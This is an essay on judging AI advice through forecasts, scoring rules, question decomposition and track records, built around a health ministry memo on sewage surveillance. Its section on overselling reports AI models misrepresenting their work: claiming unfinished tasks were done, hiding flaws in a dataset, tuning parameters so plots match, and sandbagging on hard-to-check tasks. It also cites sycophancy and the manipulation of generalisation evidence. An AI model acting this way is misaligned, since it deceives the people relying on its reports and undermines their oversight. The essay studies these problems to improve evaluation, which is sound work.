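# Checking AI strategic and conceptual advice through forecasts and track records

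## Why strategic and conceptual advice is hard to check

Strategic advice recommends a course of action when the outcome is uncertain. Conceptual advice concerns how to think about a question, such as whether an argument is sound or which considerations should count. People have long sought both from consultants, civil servants and scholars, and now ask AI systems too. A programmer can run code as soon as an AI system produces it, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line, but a minister has no comparable way to test a strategy paper before the decision is due.

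One response, borrowed from forecasting, is for the adviser to turn parts of its advice into probabilities of events that will clearly either happen or not. Someone scores those probabilities once the outcomes are known, and the scores build up into a track record. The client then uses that record to decide how far to trust the parts of the advice that no outcome will settle, though this last step is contentious.

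### A memo to a health ministry

Suppose a health ministry has money for one of two projects. It can enlarge its stockpile of vaccines, or it can build a network that samples sewage at treatment plants and sequences the genetic material in it, so as to spot a new pathogen before the hospitals fill up. The ministry asks an AI system, which recommends the sewage network in a ten-page memo. Those pages mix four quite different sorts of content:

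- Facts and predictions. The national laboratory can sequence a sample within five days. There is a 15% chance that a new strain of influenza will spread from person to person in a neighbouring country within three years.
- Claims about what the decision will cause. With the network, the ministry will learn of the next outbreak two weeks earlier than it would have without it.
- Conceptual claims. The ministry should not estimate pandemic losses by averaging over the past forty years, because most of the expected harm lies in events worse than any in that record.
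- Value judgements. Protection against a rare catastrophe deserves the money even if some people die of ordinary diseases that the larger stockpile would have prevented.

The ministry can check the claim about the laboratory with a phone call this afternoon. The influenza prediction may take the full three years to check. The claim about two weeks of extra warning is harder to check because it compares what happens with the network to what would happen without it, and only one of these will occur. If the ministry builds the network, it will see when the network raised the alarm, but it will have to estimate when doctors would have noticed on their own.

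The advice against averaging is a conceptual claim, meaning one that people judge mainly by thinking and arguing because no experiment or proof settles it in time. Both forty more years without a pandemic and a pandemic next spring would be compatible with it. Even perfect knowledge of the future would not settle the value judgement.

The recommendation to fund the sewage network depends on all four. An official could accept every fact and forecast in the memo and still reject the recommendation because she thinks the reasoning about rare disasters is confused or weighs the deaths differently.

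The memo's omissions are also hard to check. An epidemiologist can examine a flaw that the AI system points out in the stockpile plan. But if the system reports that it found no serious flaw in the sewage plan, she can confirm this only by searching for everything it might have missed, which means almost redoing the whole analysis.

### Metrics, experiments and "thinking about it"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes much the same problem for AI developers in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Developers who want AI systems to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, need to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith sorts fields by how people evaluate their output.

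"Number-go-up" fields have a clear metric, and the main question is whether it improved. Carlsmith's example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. The sewage project also has some metrics, such as the share of deliberately contaminated test samples in which the laboratory finds the pathogen.

Work in what Carlsmith calls normal science can't be judged by a single number. Scientists ask whether an experiment was well run, whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, and whether the mathematics is right. These questions are fuzzier, but Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering them, because experiments repeatedly test ideas against the world and because mathematics and logic supply checks that most experts accept. He finds some support for this in fields where one of these is weaker. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain,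 economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to resolve disputes over theories without testable predictions. An example of a normal science question is whether traces of a virus appear in sewage before patients appear in clinics.

The last of his categories is conceptual research, with philosophy, futurism and some political debate as the standard cases. Here the central tool is, in his words, "thinking about it", along with arguing, and afterwards nobody gets to see the answer. He rates the human record of evaluating such work as pretty weak, because disagreements in these fields are widespread and persistent. (He does allow that philosophers often agree on which work is good while disagreeing about the answers. He still counts the remaining disagreement as a reason for pessimism.)

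Whether research is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how people can evaluate it at the time they have to judge it, and he explicitly rules out abstractness as the criterion. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside his category because physicists could evaluate it through its predictions and mathematics. An AI system might therefore be very good at reasoning about rare disasters even though the ministry could not tell this from reading the memo.

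### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

Someone who cannot judge a piece of work may still be able to judge where it came from. Carlsmith separates output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, a reader could check a string theory textbook by trying to follow its claims, but most people would do better to ask about peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it.

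Real judgements usually mix the two, sometimes without the judge noticing. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective finds Bob's alibi detailed and consistent, and believes it. That judgement rests partly on the story itself and partly on a belief that Bob could not make up so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

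A fluent, well-organised ten-page memo used to be decent evidence that a competent person had spent days on a problem. An AI system can now produce one in minutes whether or not the analysis is any good, so the ministry can now learn very little from how polished a memo is.

If the analyst were human, the ministry would also have some evidence about her motives. Her manager would have worked with her and would have grounds to think she is mostly trying to get things right. Carlsmith notes that this kind of evidence is harder to get for AI systems, so evaluators have to rely more on reading the output. He lists several ways this can fail. One is sycophancy, where the content appeals to the evaluator's biases, as when a minister who already likes surveillance gets a memo in favour of it. Another is reward hacking, where a system cheats to get a good evaluation. Evaluators may also be clueless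 about what to make of the output.

Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation of AI systems as a problem of generalisation. People want to use a system's behaviour on tasks they can check to predict its behaviour on tasks they can't. One way to study this is to test how a system generalises between tasks that people can check. Suppose graders can mark physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. They can train a system on level one, test it on level two, and take the result as evidence about level three. Carlsmith notes that this method fails if the system deliberately manipulates the evidence about how it generalises.

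### Overselling on tasks that are hard to check

That jump is some cause for worry even when nobody suspects a system of plotting. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models he had worked with extensively, oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly had not. This happened mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard for a program to check. He reports a slightly different problem on conceptual and writing tasks, where the models seemed barely to try.

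In one of his cases, he had a model build a set of questions that were each supposed to require several steps of reasoning. The model put the answer to an intermediate step into the question itself, which made the dataset nearly useless. When he asked to see some of the data, the model displayed a neatly formatted sample without mentioning any problem. It identified the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

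Having a separate copy of the model review the work helped, but less than one might hope. The write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewers too. The reviewers' ratings sometimes correlated surprisingly poorly with actual progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated accomplished less but looked better. A ministry that asked another AI system to assess the sewage memo could have the same problem.

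Greenblatt is reporting his own experience, without a systematic count across users or a controlled comparison between models. He notes that his usage is atypical because he gives the models very hard tasks and lets them run unattended for long periods, which probably makes the problems more common and more visible. In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong, several users described similar behaviour, and one quoted the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who found while writing a paper with Claude that it had been adjusting parameters to make plots match. However, people with a bad experience are more likely to post about it. An employee of an AI laboratory objected that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly, and Greenblatt agreed on that point. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic claimed improvement on many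 of these behaviours when it released the next version, Opus 4.7.

The pattern has a plausible explanation, which makes it harder to dismiss as one man's bad luck. Developers train these models partly by grading their work and reinforcing whatever earns a good grade. As a commenter in the same discussion put it, training can favour real success over apparent success only where the grader can tell them apart. On a hard-to-check task the grader can't, and appearing to succeed is usually easier than succeeding. Greenblatt also attributes most of the problem to how graders score such tasks in training. If that is right, the memo is unreliable for the same reason the ministry has difficulty judging it, which is that this kind of work is hard to check.

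Greenblatt doubts that people will be able to avoid this problem by refusing all such advice. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), he argues that as AI systems grow more capable, not deferring to them becomes increasingly uncompetitive, including on strategic decisions. He is mainly thinking of managing risks from AI itself. Deferring safely would require systems with good judgement "even in domains with poor or non-existent feedback loops". He adds that humans might keep making the strategic choices for a while if early systems are bad at them.

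### Hard to check now, or hard to check ever

One reader replied to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that a lot of work which seems hard to check is only hard to check at first. For example, a strategy memo is hard to evaluate on the day it arrives, but much easier six months later, when some of its predictions have come true or failed.

Carlsmith's category of conceptual research covers both situations. He includes futurism in it, while noting that questions about the future do have true answers, which just aren't available when the judgement is due. The influenza prediction in the sewage memo, for example, can't be checked on Monday, but anyone will be able to look up the answer in three years. The claim about averaging over forty years will never have an answer to look up. Later events may make it look better or worse, but people will still have to argue about what those events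 show.

Waiting to see whether a prediction comes true can be too slow, even where it works as a check. The ministry has to choose this year, so the outcome of the influenza prediction will come too late to inform that choice. The outcome can still help with the next decision by showing how good the adviser was, which is the reason for keeping a record of predictions and outcomes.

### Forecasts and scores

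A forecast gives the probability of a stated event, and people will later see whether that event happened. "Influenza remains a serious threat" is not a forecast. The 15% in the memo is almost one, but it lacks resolution criteria, the written rule for when, how and from which source someone will judge whether the event happened. For example, the event could count as having happened if the World Health Organization reports sustained person-to-person spread of a new influenza strain in one of four named countries before a given date. A forecast has resolved once someone has applied the rule.

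Even a careful writer can easily fall short of this, as Greenblatt does. He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost completely eliminated. He describes the range of tasks he has in mind, but he sets no threshold for "greatly reduced" and names no judge, so two reasonable people could look at the models of April 2027 and disagree about whether he was right.

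The most common way to score resolved forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecaster who says 80% twice and is right once:

80%, and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04  
80%, and it does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The mean is 0.34. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and somebody who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so this forecaster would have done better to shrug. (Two questions are far too few to conclude anything about skill.)

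Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an adviser is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened before. If new influenza strains had spread in the region in two of the past forty years, the base rate would be 5% a year, or roughly 14% over three years if the years are independent. The adviser's forecast of 15% would then add almost nothing to the base rate. A superforecaster is a person selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, which makes superforecasters a natural human benchmark for an AI system. An adviser's track record is the full set of its resolved forecasts with their scores, including those that went badly.

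The proposal is to use an adviser's record on claims that can be checked to decide how far to trust its other advice. The ministry would have the sewage memo broken into forecasts as far as possible, and add the system's forecasts on other subjects until there were enough to judge its record. If the record was good, the ministry would give more weight to the system's advice about rare disasters. In Carlsmith's terms, this is process-focused evaluation. The ministry would use the influenza forecast partly to learn about influenza and partly as evidence about the system that produced it.

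Accurate forecasts are evidence of sound strategic advice only if whatever makes a system accurate about outbreaks and laboratory times also makes it sound on how to reason about disasters without precedent. The system must also bring the same effort and candour to questions whose answers nobody will ever check. Greenblatt's experience is discouraging here, since he saw both decline as checking got harder. Forecasting accuracy has no bearing on how many ordinary deaths a ministry should accept for protection against a catastrophe that may never come. That is a value judgement the ministry will have to make itself.

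## Breaking a piece of advice into predictions that can be resolved

Before the ministry can score the system that wrote the sewage memo, someone has to extract forecasts from the memo's ten pages. Forecasting organisations have a routine for this, and *Issue Decomposition* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2022) describes one version. The staff start with a strategic issue that is too broad to forecast and identify its drivers, the factors that push it one way or the other. For each driver, they look for signals, which are events or statistics that show where the driver is heading, and write forecasting questions about them. They then combine the forecasts into a picture of the whole issue.

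### From the memo to a list of questions

An official would first list every claim the recommendation depends on, including unstated ones, such as the assumption that the network will open on time. She would then sort the claims into facts and predictions, causal claims, conceptual claims and value judgements, and draft a question for each claim that some outcome could settle.

| Claim behind the recommendation | Draft question |
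|---|---|
| The laboratory can sequence a sample within five days. | Will its median time in 2028 be five days or less? |
| A new influenza strain may spread in a neighbouring country (15%). | Will the World Health Organization report such spread by the end of 2029? |
| The network will give two weeks' extra warning. | Will the network give useful early warning of outbreaks? |
| The network will open on time (unstated). | Will at least 20 plants be sending weekly samples by 31 December 2027? |
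| The ministry should not average losses over the past forty years. | None |
| Protection against a rare catastrophe deserves the money. | None |

The unstated claim may be the least reliable. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that for questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no.

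The question about early warning is no good as it stands. J. Peter Scoblic and the political scientist Philip Tetlock recommend a "clairvoyance test" for such wording: a genuine clairvoyant should be able to answer without asking what the question means. "Will I fall in love?" fails this test, as Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) explain in *A Better Crystal Ball*, and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. Here the clairvoyant would have to ask which outbreaks count, how early is early, what makes a warning useful, and when the period ends. A repaired version might read:

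> In at least half of the district measles outbreaks that begin in 2028, will the laboratory report measles virus in the district's sewage 14 or more days before doctors confirm the first patient? The answer will be based on the national disease register and the laboratory's dated reports as they stand on 30 June 2029. The question will not be scored if the register lists fewer than four such outbreaks.

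The date of the laboratory's report matters because a sample gives no warning until the laboratory reports on it. Requiring at least four outbreaks prevents one lucky detection from deciding the answer. The official should also confirm that the register will publish the dates she needs. A human checker reviewed 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had produced and found three that could not be properly resolved. Two named sources that did not publish the required data, and the third depended on data collection that a US government shutdown had halted.

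Question writers at the Forecasting Research Institute also imagine cases in which a question would resolve yes even though the thing they care about had not happened. For example, a laboratory that reported measles in every district every week would always be early. So the official also needs a question about false alarms, such as how many of the laboratory's reports will not be followed by a confirmed patient within a month.

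Even the repaired question does not fully match the memo. Measles is a known virus, while the memo is mostly about unknown ones. The question also compares the network with doctors who know that the network exists, which is not quite the memo's comparison. And it resolves only if the ministry builds the network, so the system's answer is a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if some event or decision occurs.

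### How much one answer should move a belief

A list like this can easily run to fifty questions, and the ones worth keeping are those whose answers could change the decision. Suppose the official gives the advice a 0.5 chance of being sound. She expects the measles question to resolve yes with probability 0.8 if the advice is sound and 0.5 if it is not, since a network could spot measles early and still be a poor use of money. If the answer is yes, Bayes' rule gives

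0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62.

That is a modest gain for two or three years of waiting. A quicker way to get the same result is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which turns even odds into 1.6 to 1. If three independent indicators of the same strength all resolve yes, even odds become 1.6³, or about 4.1 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

A no would change her probability more than a yes would. Its likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which would lower her probability from 0.50 to 0.29. Two yeses and one no would leave it at 0.51, almost unchanged.

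The figure of 0.80 holds only if the three indicators are independent. If all three just reflect whether the national laboratory has a good director, they will always succeed or fail together, so three successes bring her probability to 0.62, the same as one success would. If there is an even chance that they share such a cause and an even chance that they are independent, three successes bring it to 0.68.

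An adviser could look good by offering indicators that are likely to come true whether or not its advice is sound. If an indicator has a probability of 0.95 when the advice is sound and 0.9 when it isn't, seeing it come true would raise her confidence in the advice only from 0.50 to 0.51. So she should write down both conditional probabilities, along with the system's forecast, before the ministry commits any money. Once she knows the outcome, it is too easy to exaggerate or play down how much the indicator mattered.

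### Question clusters

The arithmetic is a reason to use several different indicators rather than one, and Scoblic and Tetlock had proposed much the same for foreign policy. They wanted to combine forecasting with scenario planning, in which planners imagine several quite different futures without putting odds on them. Scenarios cover the big picture, but a government can't tell from them which future to prepare for. Forecasters do give odds, but on narrow questions, such as the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by December. Policymakers want to know how far China will threaten US interests over decades.

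Scoblic and Tetlock suggest asking a cluster of short-run questions for each scenario. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described four possible Chinas in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. For the triumphant one, the questions include whether China will control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network will overtake Voice of America among African audiences. No single answer should decide the debate, but if the forecasts on all the questions move in the same direction, planners have a reason to revisit their strategy before any of the events has happened.

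*A Better Crystal Ball* proposes the method but doesn't test it. People are also poor at picking signposts. Scoblic and Tetlock themselves cite an analysis of nearly two million US diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at telling which current events would matter to history. Using a diverse cluster of signposts limits the damage from one bad choice. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accordingly recommend choosing indicators that each correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with the others. They admit they have no objective way to ensure that people choose these indicators well.

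### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure whether one way of choosing questions beats another. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee gave a probability, then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a nearer date, typically 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. They chose the best event, gave a new probability assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates, which produced a chain of events leading towards the ultimate question.

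A separate team turned the results into questions. One expert had described a "warning shot" in which AI systems lock many people out of some important part of their lives. The team's question lists thresholds for this, and the warning shot counts as having happened if any one of them is met by 2030. One threshold is that AI systems keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

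The interviews yielded 75 questions. Eight superforecasters gave each one about a minute's thought, and the researchers then cut the list to thirteen for a slower round of roughly twenty minutes per question. For each question *c*, the raters estimated how likely it was to resolve yes and how likely the ultimate outcome *U* would be if it did. From these numbers, the researchers calculated the value of information:

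VOI = P(c) × D[P(U|c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U|not c), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability has moved from an old one. If the old probability is p and the new one is q, D equals q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Dividing VOI by its largest possible value gives the share of the rater's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. For the official's measles indicator, that share is about 7%, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the possibility that the answer is no.

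A question has high VOI when its answer is likely to change the rater's estimate and is itself reasonably uncertain. Karger and colleagues give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly change anyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction but is so improbable that forecasters would learn almost nothing by asking about it. They had also proposed a measure based on disagreement, which divides the gap between the average forecasts on the yes and no branches by how much forecasters differ within each branch. On that measure, whether the Red Sox will win the World Series scores about zero as a guide to AI risk.

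McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with popular AI questions from two public forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response, would remove 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the most informative platform question.

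"Informative" here means that eight people expected to change their minds. Nobody has checked whether they will, and the first questions don't resolve until around 2030. The averages are also sensitive to individual raters. The voting and asset-freezing question scored so well partly because one rater rated it very highly, and every question had at least one rater who would learn little or nothing from it. Many raters also struggled at first to make their conditional forecasts logically consistent.

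The most useful finding for a ministry may be that the two groups disagreed about how informative a question was. The researchers also surveyed eleven experts who were worried about AI risk. Those experts rated one question the most informative, at 14.7%. It asked whether, by 2070, there would still be no highly capable AI system that passes tests of alignment. The superforecasters, who were sceptical of the risk, gave it 0.37%, though with so few people the difference could be noise. If only supporters of the sewage network pick the questions, the answers may not persuade its critics. The institute has a second measure for such cases, the value of discrimination, which estimates how much an answer would narrow the disagreement between two particular people.

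### Having language models write the questions

More than twenty interviews and 75 hand-written questions are a lot of work for one memo. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch automated both writing and resolving questions. They gave language models 2,500 short texts, mostly news articles, and had agents with web access propose 14,073 rough questions. Other agents added exact resolution criteria, and a further set graded each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. The researchers kept only questions with the top grade on all three. After removing duplicates, they had 1,499, about one in nine of the rough questions.

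The questions covered events between mid-October and the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 settled disagreements. The human check of 100 questions found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have thrown out. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 3.9% of the questions are unusable (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the system resolves 4.9% incorrectly (1.6% to 9.8%). Metaculus, a leading platform with human-written questions, has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the automated questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or flawed and called another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

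Agents did badly when they had to query a database or establish that something obscure had not happened. This matters for the sewage network because a lack of news is good evidence that nobody attacked Greenland, but very weak evidence that a provincial sewage plant had no false alarm. A person would probably have to determine whether one occurred.

Splitting a question into parts may also make the forecast more accurate. For 500 of the questions, the researchers had an agent write three to five subquestions, researched and forecast those, and gave the results to the model making the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of random resamples of the data. This is encouraging but not conclusive. The subquestions also came with extra research, some of it done two days later, so it isn't clear that splitting the question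 caused the improvement. All of the gain came from better calibration. Discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, got slightly worse.

This system solves a different problem from the ministry's. Its questions are good for comparing forecasters and all resolve within about three months, but nobody measured whether the answers would change anyone's decision. The system could do much of the drafting and looking up, but the client should still choose the questions, or at least somebody other than the adviser whose record is at stake should.

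### Are the checkable parts the ones that matter least?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that an excellent record on laboratory turnaround times may not show the ministry whether the broader advice is sound. Karger and colleagues call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly and cleanly tend to have a debatable bearing on the long-run issue, while the indisputably relevant ones take decades to resolve or never do.

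The conditional trees study provides some evidence for the sceptic's view. The worried experts expected questions resolving in 2050 or later to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, against 0.63% for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043). But three of the superforecasters' top five questions resolve by 2030, so near-term questions can still be useful to some forecasters.

The memo's central argument is harder to test than either. Suppose the official puts numbers on the dispute about averaging. If the memo's reasoning is right, a pandemic worse than any in the forty-year record has a 3% chance each year, and if the critics are right, 1%. Three years without such a pandemic then have a probability of 0.91 on the memo's view and 0.97 on the critics' view. Although the question is well defined and highly relevant, those three years would lower her belief in the memo's view only from 0.50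 to 0.48.

I think the sceptic is right about this part of the memo, but not all of it. If the laboratory takes three weeks to sequence a sample, the sewage plan fails even if its philosophy is sound. Facts that look minor can rule out a recommendation even when they can't show that it's right. The system's answers to dull questions also add to its track record.

### Numbers without reasons

Decision makers also complain that they can't see what a forecast of "15%" is based on or what should change it. If two advisers both say 70%, an official doesn't know whether they read the same report or have separate evidence, in which case she should perhaps be more confident than either. Karger and colleagues concede the point and add that a forecaster can be right for the wrong reasons.

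Decomposition answers part of this complaint because it shows which estimates produced a number. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a reader borrow another forecaster's decomposition and fill in her own probabilities. Suppose the system gives the sewage network a 0.6 chance of catching the next serious pathogen before the clinics do, and the ministry a 0.5 chance of acting within a week if that happens. Multiplying these gives a 0.30 chance of a timely response. The official, who has worked at the ministry for twenty years, keeps the first number but lowers the second to 0.2, and gets 0.12. The decomposition shows that she disagrees with the system only about the ministry, which she could not have learned from the 0.30 alone.

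A chain of probabilities doesn't explain why each link has the value it does. Karger and colleagues propose scoring the explanations. One team of forecasters reads another team's reasoning and may revise its forecasts, and the explanation's score is the resulting change in accuracy. If a reader moves from 0.3 to 0.5 and the event happens, her squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, so the explanation scores 0.24. If the event doesn't happen, her error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the explanation scores −0.16. This method would penalise a persuasive memo that made its readers' forecasts less accurate. But it works only when the outcome eventually becomes known, so it cannot score the argument about averaging.

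### What is left over

The official now has perhaps a dozen good questions, but none for the value judgement or for the claim about averaging, which needs a different kind of check. The memo's omissions are also as hard to check as before, because her list covers only the considerations she or the system thought of.

Combining the answers takes judgement as well. The RAND Forecasting Initiative relies on managers, analysts and subject experts to say how the separate forecasts bear on the larger issue. The official made that judgement when she gave early detection of measles a probability of 0.8 if the network is a good investment and 0.5 if it isn't. A colleague who thinks early detection is equally likely in either case would use 0.8 for both. The success that raised her probability that the network is a good investment to 0.62 would then leave his at 0.50.

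## Checking conceptual claims through later judgements and results

The official found no question for the memo's claim about averaging because no event will settle it. She can still ask the system related questions that will resolve, such as what a panel of careful judges will conclude after a month's study, what research results should turn up if the claim is right, or how likely its own argument is to survive an attempt to refute it. None of these questions is the same as whether the claim is true, but she can score the system's answer to each.

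### Predicting a careful judge

Suppose the system's memos contain a hundred conceptual claims, and the ministry can pay a panel to study only ten. The system first gives the probability that the panel would uphold each of the hundred. The ministry then draws ten at random, the panel studies those, and the system's score depends on them alone. Since nobody knows in advance which ten will come up, a forecaster who wants a good score has to take equal care over all hundred. That goes some way towards fixing the problem Greenblatt ran into, where models did worse on work that was hard to check. (If the forecasters are people, the pay has to rise to match. Someone who would forecast a claim for $10 needs $100 per judged claim when the panel judges one in ten.)

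*Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how the team behind Foretold, an online prediction platform, tried this on economic history. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for spot-checking the claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, such as the claim that Britain's legal climate had favoured industry more than the continent's. Forecasters predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each. She then had six hours to research claims drawn at random, and got through eight.

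The team used a logarithmic score, which depends on the probability a forecaster gave to the answer that turned out right, with zero as a perfect score. The average forecast of 19 people recruited through forecasting circles scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that happens. Van Nostrand had also made a three-minute guess at each of her own conclusions, and those guesses scored about −4, roughly the score for giving 5% to an event that happens. A group of online crowdworkers did about as badly, though they worked under several disadvantages.

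The nineteen outside forecasters predicted Van Nostrand's careful judgements much better than Van Nostrand's own first impressions did. They cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, and yielded a little under three quarters as much information per unit of money. Most of the gain came from the first two predictions, so a smaller group might have been better value. The team describes the project as an exploration rather than a controlled study, and the sample was only eight claims from one book.

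An earlier project tried to use machines to predict people's careful judgements, which take a lot of time and effort to make. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) hoped to train a program on many quick judgements and a few slow ones, since a person's first guess is often a clue to their considered answer. The project, a collaboration between the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people.

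Participants gave probabilities for statements comparing quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and for statements by American politicians. Each person answered after 15 or 30 seconds and could then revise the answer twice. The "slow" judgements took at most a little over four minutes for the quantities and eight for the politicians' statements, far less than a month of study.

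The best program predicted people's slow answers about quantities with a mean squared error of 0.098, against 0.138 for always predicting 50%. When the researchers removed nearly all the slow answers from the training data, the error rose only to 0.114, which suggests that quick judgements can replace many slow ones. On the political statements, the program did only slightly better than always predicting 50%, with an error of 0.123 against 0.137. It pooled other people's answers without using the text of the questions, so it could not have helped with a claim nobody had judged yet.

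Evans and colleagues conclude that their dataset was a poor testbed, because a few extra minutes changed people's answers less than they had hoped and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. They advise choosing tasks on which more work keeps improving the answer. Language models can now read the question, but that advice still applies to the ministry. If a month's study wouldn't change the panel's mind about averaging, forecasting its verdict after a month amounts to forecasting its first impression.

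### Predicting results the claim implies

A conceptual claim often has consequences that an experiment can test. For example, someone who argues that psychologists put too much faith in surprising results from small studies should be able to predict which published findings other laboratories will fail to replicate.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues had psychologists bet on whether research findings would replicate. Each trader got $100 to buy and sell contracts that paid $1 if a given finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 40 cents corresponds roughly to a 40% chance. A finding counted as replicated if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original (or, for one original result that found no effect, if the new study also found none).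 Of 41 completed replications, 16 succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets predicted 29 of the 41 results correctly, or 71%. The average forecast from a survey of the same people before trading was right 58% of the time, and giving more weight to self-declared experts lowered that to 50%.

The 71% is less impressive given that betting against every study would have been right 61% of the time. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. The markets were right on 73% of the findings, whereas betting the same way on every finding would have been right only about half the time. Traders still overestimated how often findings would replicate. Their average price was 63 cents, implying a 63% chance of replication, but only 49% of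 the findings replicated.

A replication can fail even when the effect is real, or succeed by luck when it isn't. Dreber and colleagues allowed for this when they used the market prices to estimate the probability that each hypothesis was true. The median probability was 9% before any testing, 56% after the original publication and 98% after a successful replication. Even when an effect is real, people can still disagree about whether the proposed theory explains it.

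Language models can now make predictions of this sort about AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two methods from the same paper had done better on a set of benchmarks, giving it descriptions of the methods but not the results. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search older papers. After training, it chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the training, it scored about 52%. However, the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the methods, which lowers an inconsistent model's score.

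On 45 pairs about language processing, the system got 64.4% right. The majority view of five specialists, who together spent over 45 minutes on each pair, got 48.9%. On another 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, whose outcomes the model could not have seen, it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak evidence.

The model reached 77% accuracy when it was trained only on outcomes. When the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 48%. They suspect that the reasoning it learned from was poor. This is the most awkward finding for somebody who wants advice, because the version that predicted well gave no argument that anyone could inspect.

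Newer models do better, even without special training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much various changes to an AI system would help. Across five settings, the correlation between its ranking of the changes and their true ranking averaged 0.51 (0 would be no relation and 1 a perfect match). The average rose to 0.77 when the model could read records of earlier experiments in the same setting. In one of the settings, having the model reason as hard as possible raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records raised it to 0.89.

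That last comparison suggests that models would improve less on purely conceptual questions. Most of the improvement came from seeing how similar ideas had turned out, and a dispute like the one about averaging has no record of past outcomes. Predicting which changes would work, as the model did, is also a narrower skill than judging whether the idea behind them is sound.

A good experiment can still reduce disagreement about a broader question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines forecasts of a randomised trial that tested whether language models make people better at laboratory work. Superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology did. After the forecasters saw the result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak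 fell into a much narrower range. Because they saw both at once, some of the narrowing may have come from people moving towards the group's view.

### Asking a system whether its argument will hold up

The official could also ask the system for the probability that its argument about averaging will hold up under expert scrutiny. A related test in mathematics, where a proof can be checked for certain, gives some idea of how much to trust that probability.

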